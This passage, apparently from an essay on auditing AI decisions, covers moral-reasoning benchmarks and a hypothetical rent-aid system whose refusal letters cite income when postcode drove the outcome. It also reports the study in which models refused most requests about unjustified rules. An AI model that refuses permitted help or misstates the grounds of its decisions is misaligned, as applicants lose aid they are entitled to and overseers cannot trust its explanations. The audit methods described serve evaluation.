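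The models, all from 2025, met about 80% of the criteria for avoiding harm but fewer than half of those for weighing considerations against one another. Handoko, Siegel and Lee (2026), in a summary also titled *MoReBench*, describe an AI chess tutor whose students rely on it so much that they have stopped thinking for themselves. If the tutor cuts back its help, they might lose an important tournament. GPT-5-mini's answer included this trade-off and a way to handle it. Gemini 2.5 Pro's answer included the possible harm to learning but didn't weigh it against the tournament.

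Zhu and Lazar (2026), in *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?*, think these scores make models look worse than they are. They asked models to write criteria, as the experts had. Three leading models' lists captured 83.6% to 89.0% of the points in the experts' lists, although the same models' ordinary answers had scored only about 70%. Many of the experts' criteria also broke the benchmark's own drafting rules, and rewriting those criteria raised the models' scores by 18.4 points on average.

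This is good evidence that models can identify the considerations relevant to a case. But a small model, Mistral 7B, captured 85.7% of the experts' points, more than Gemini 2.5 Pro, while its ordinary answers scored only 54.1%. So a model can list the right considerations and still use them poorly. Dana's system might decide by postcode even if it could list everything relevant to emergency rent aid when asked.

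Lazar argues that coherence across many cases is better evidence than a single case that a model's justifications match what drives its choices, because current models can easily justify either side of a single case. In one test, his group wrote seven versions of each of 100 statements, gradually increasing the feature that made the option attractive. They asked models to choose between each version and a fixed alternative. A coherent model should choose the option more often as that feature increases. The best models scored between 70% and 80% for coherence.

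### An audit of 200 refusals

An auditor can apply the same idea to rent aid. Suppose she picks 200 refusals at random from those whose letters cite only the applicant's income. She confirms that each applicant met every other condition and had no exemption, so the income limit was the only ground for refusal under the city's rules. For each file, she makes one copy with an income just under the limit and another with a different postcode. She runs every version several times and records the usual result, because a language model can decide the same file differently each time.

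With the lower income, the system pays 8 of the 200 applicants, or 4%. With the new postcode, it pays 62, or 31%. If the letters were accurate, lowering the income would have changed every decision, and changing the postcode would have changed none. The gap is too large to be explained by chance in the choice of files, since the 95% confidence intervals run from about 2% to 8% for income and from 25% to 38% for postcode.

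The 62 cases are especially damaging for the city because those applicants were still over the limit in the altered files, and the system paid them anyway. Being over the limit was therefore not enough to get them refused, although their letters gave it as the only reason.

Despite the 4% figure, income may still have mattered in the other 192 files, since income and postcode might each have been enough for a refusal. The auditor therefore makes another copy of each file with both changes. The system now pays 150 people, made up of the 8, the 62 and 80 others.

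| What gets the applicant paid | Files | Was the letter accurate? |
|---|---|---|
| Lowering the income | 8 | Yes, income decided the case |
| Changing the postcode | 62 | No, income made no difference |
| Making both changes, but not either one alone | 80 | Partly, because each factor was enough and the letter left one out |
| None of these changes | 50 | Not fully, because something else was also enough for a refusal |

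Only 8 of the 200 letters gave the full reason. The 80 that gave part of it would still mislead anyone who reapplied with a lower income.

To find out which group Dana belongs to, the auditor still has to run the same four versions of Dana's own file. The audit also doesn't explain why postcodes matter. The system may have copied the habits of past caseworkers, or it may be using postcodes as a stand-in for rent levels or ethnicity. The auditor could investigate by varying the rent while keeping the postcode fixed. Like the researchers who plant hints in questions, she can detect only influences she thinks to vary, and the 50 unexplained files show that she has missed at least one.

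The figures also depend on the changes she chose. The system may apply a vaguer limit than the council's, and would have paid many more people if their incomes had been far below it. She could check this by trying seven incomes for each applicant, from well above the limit down to zero. If the system applies the council's rule, decisions should change sharply at the limit. If some of the replacement postcodes were in districts that the system also treats badly, the 31% figure understates the effect of postcode.

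Even if lowering the income had changed all 200 decisions, the recorded incomes could still be wrong and the limit could still be unfair.

### Dana corrects a fact

The auditor can do all this without speaking to any applicants. Now suppose the housing office tells Dana which income figure the system used. She sends in payslips that show the payroll error, and her employer confirms it. Her true income is under the limit, so the rules require the city to pay her.

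The city can run two tests of how the system responds. In the first, an official enters the correct figure in a clean copy of the file and runs the system on it without mentioning a complaint. In the second, Dana makes the correction herself, in a conversation with a version of the system that has the authority to change its decision.

| | The clean file leads to payment | The clean file leads to refusal |
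|---|---|---|
| **The system pays Dana after the conversation** | It responded to the corrected fact | It may have given way to her insistence |
| **The system refuses her after the conversation** | It did not act on a good objection | The correction made no difference, so the letter left out or misstated the reason |

If Dana's postcode was enough for a refusal, the system will also refuse the clean copy of her file and will need a new reason to give her. We should be as suspicious of a reason given only after the old one has failed as American courts are when agencies do the same.

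One successful correction is weak evidence, because the system might give in to anybody. The auditor should also recruit testers whose objections ought to fail, such as people who say that they earn less but offer no proof. Suppose 50 testers make good objections and 50 make bad ones. A system that pays 45 people in each group is responding to complaints regardless of their merits. This kind of test can reward honest concessions, because the payslips show which concessions are right. Henselmans and colleagues call for roughly this sort of evaluation, in which the people affected by a decision take part.

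Pattison, Manuali and Lazar (2026) found in *Blind Refusal* that models often fail to act on good objections in a related setting. They used a model to write 1,290 requests for help getting around a rule. Most of the rules had no good claim to be obeyed, for instance because they were absurd, officials enforced them selectively, or the user had a strong case for an exception. The models refused 75.4% of the requests about such rules. They engaged with the reason against the rule in 57.5% of cases but generally still declined to help.

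These users were asking for help to evade a rule, not appealing against a decision, and a model that can't check a stranger's story has some reason to be careful. Even so, the experiment shows that a model can discuss a good objection intelligently but barely change what it does in response. The experiment also included sound rules for comparison. Lazar reports that OpenAI's models refused at nearly the same high rate whether or not the rule was sound, while xAI's Grok helped with many requests it should have refused. A test that used only good objections would have made Grok look responsive to reasons.

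A better system might have avoided the dispute by asking Dana about the unusual payment before refusing her. Researchers have rarely tested whether a model can tell that it needs more information. Only 3 of the 69 evaluations that Snoswell and colleagues surveyed did so.

### A mistake that everyone shares

Suppose the city counts the wages of everyone in a household. Another applicant, Ruth, lives with a partner who earns well, keeps his money to himself and pays none of the rent. The system refuses her because the household's income is over the limit. The figure is correct and the letter states the real reason. If the auditor lowers the partner's wages in the file, the system pays Ruth.

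The system also defends the rule well, explaining that couples share their costs, so a household with two wages needs less help than a household with one. The councillors believe this, as do the official who signs the letter and the people whose writing the judge models were trained on. Ruth objects that she never sees the money. Everyone who assesses the exchange considers this a private matter between her and her partner, so they conclude that the system was right to hold its position. The refusal passes every test in this section even though it is wrong.

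Adding judges does not help if they make the same mistake. Two models that learned from similar text can agree 89.6% of the time partly because they overlook the same things. Human judges have a similar problem. In experiments by Kilov and colleagues, members of the public rated the responses of professional philosophers no higher than those of lay people. We cannot tell from the ratings whether the philosophers had no advantage or saw things that the raters did not recognise as important.

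The city would be more likely to find the mistake if its judges included people who have lived with a partner who controlled the money. But the city has failed to notice that such people have something to add, so it would not know to include them.

Records of what happens to people afterwards can sometimes expose an error that nobody has thought of, as health data did with the hospital algorithm. The city could follow up the tenants it refused and count how many lost their homes. If a surprising number came from households with two good wages, an official might wonder why. This would work in Ruth's case because everyone agrees that eviction is a harm, even though they are wrong about how couples share money. If the shared mistake were about which harms matter, the city would probably not collect the figures that could reveal it.
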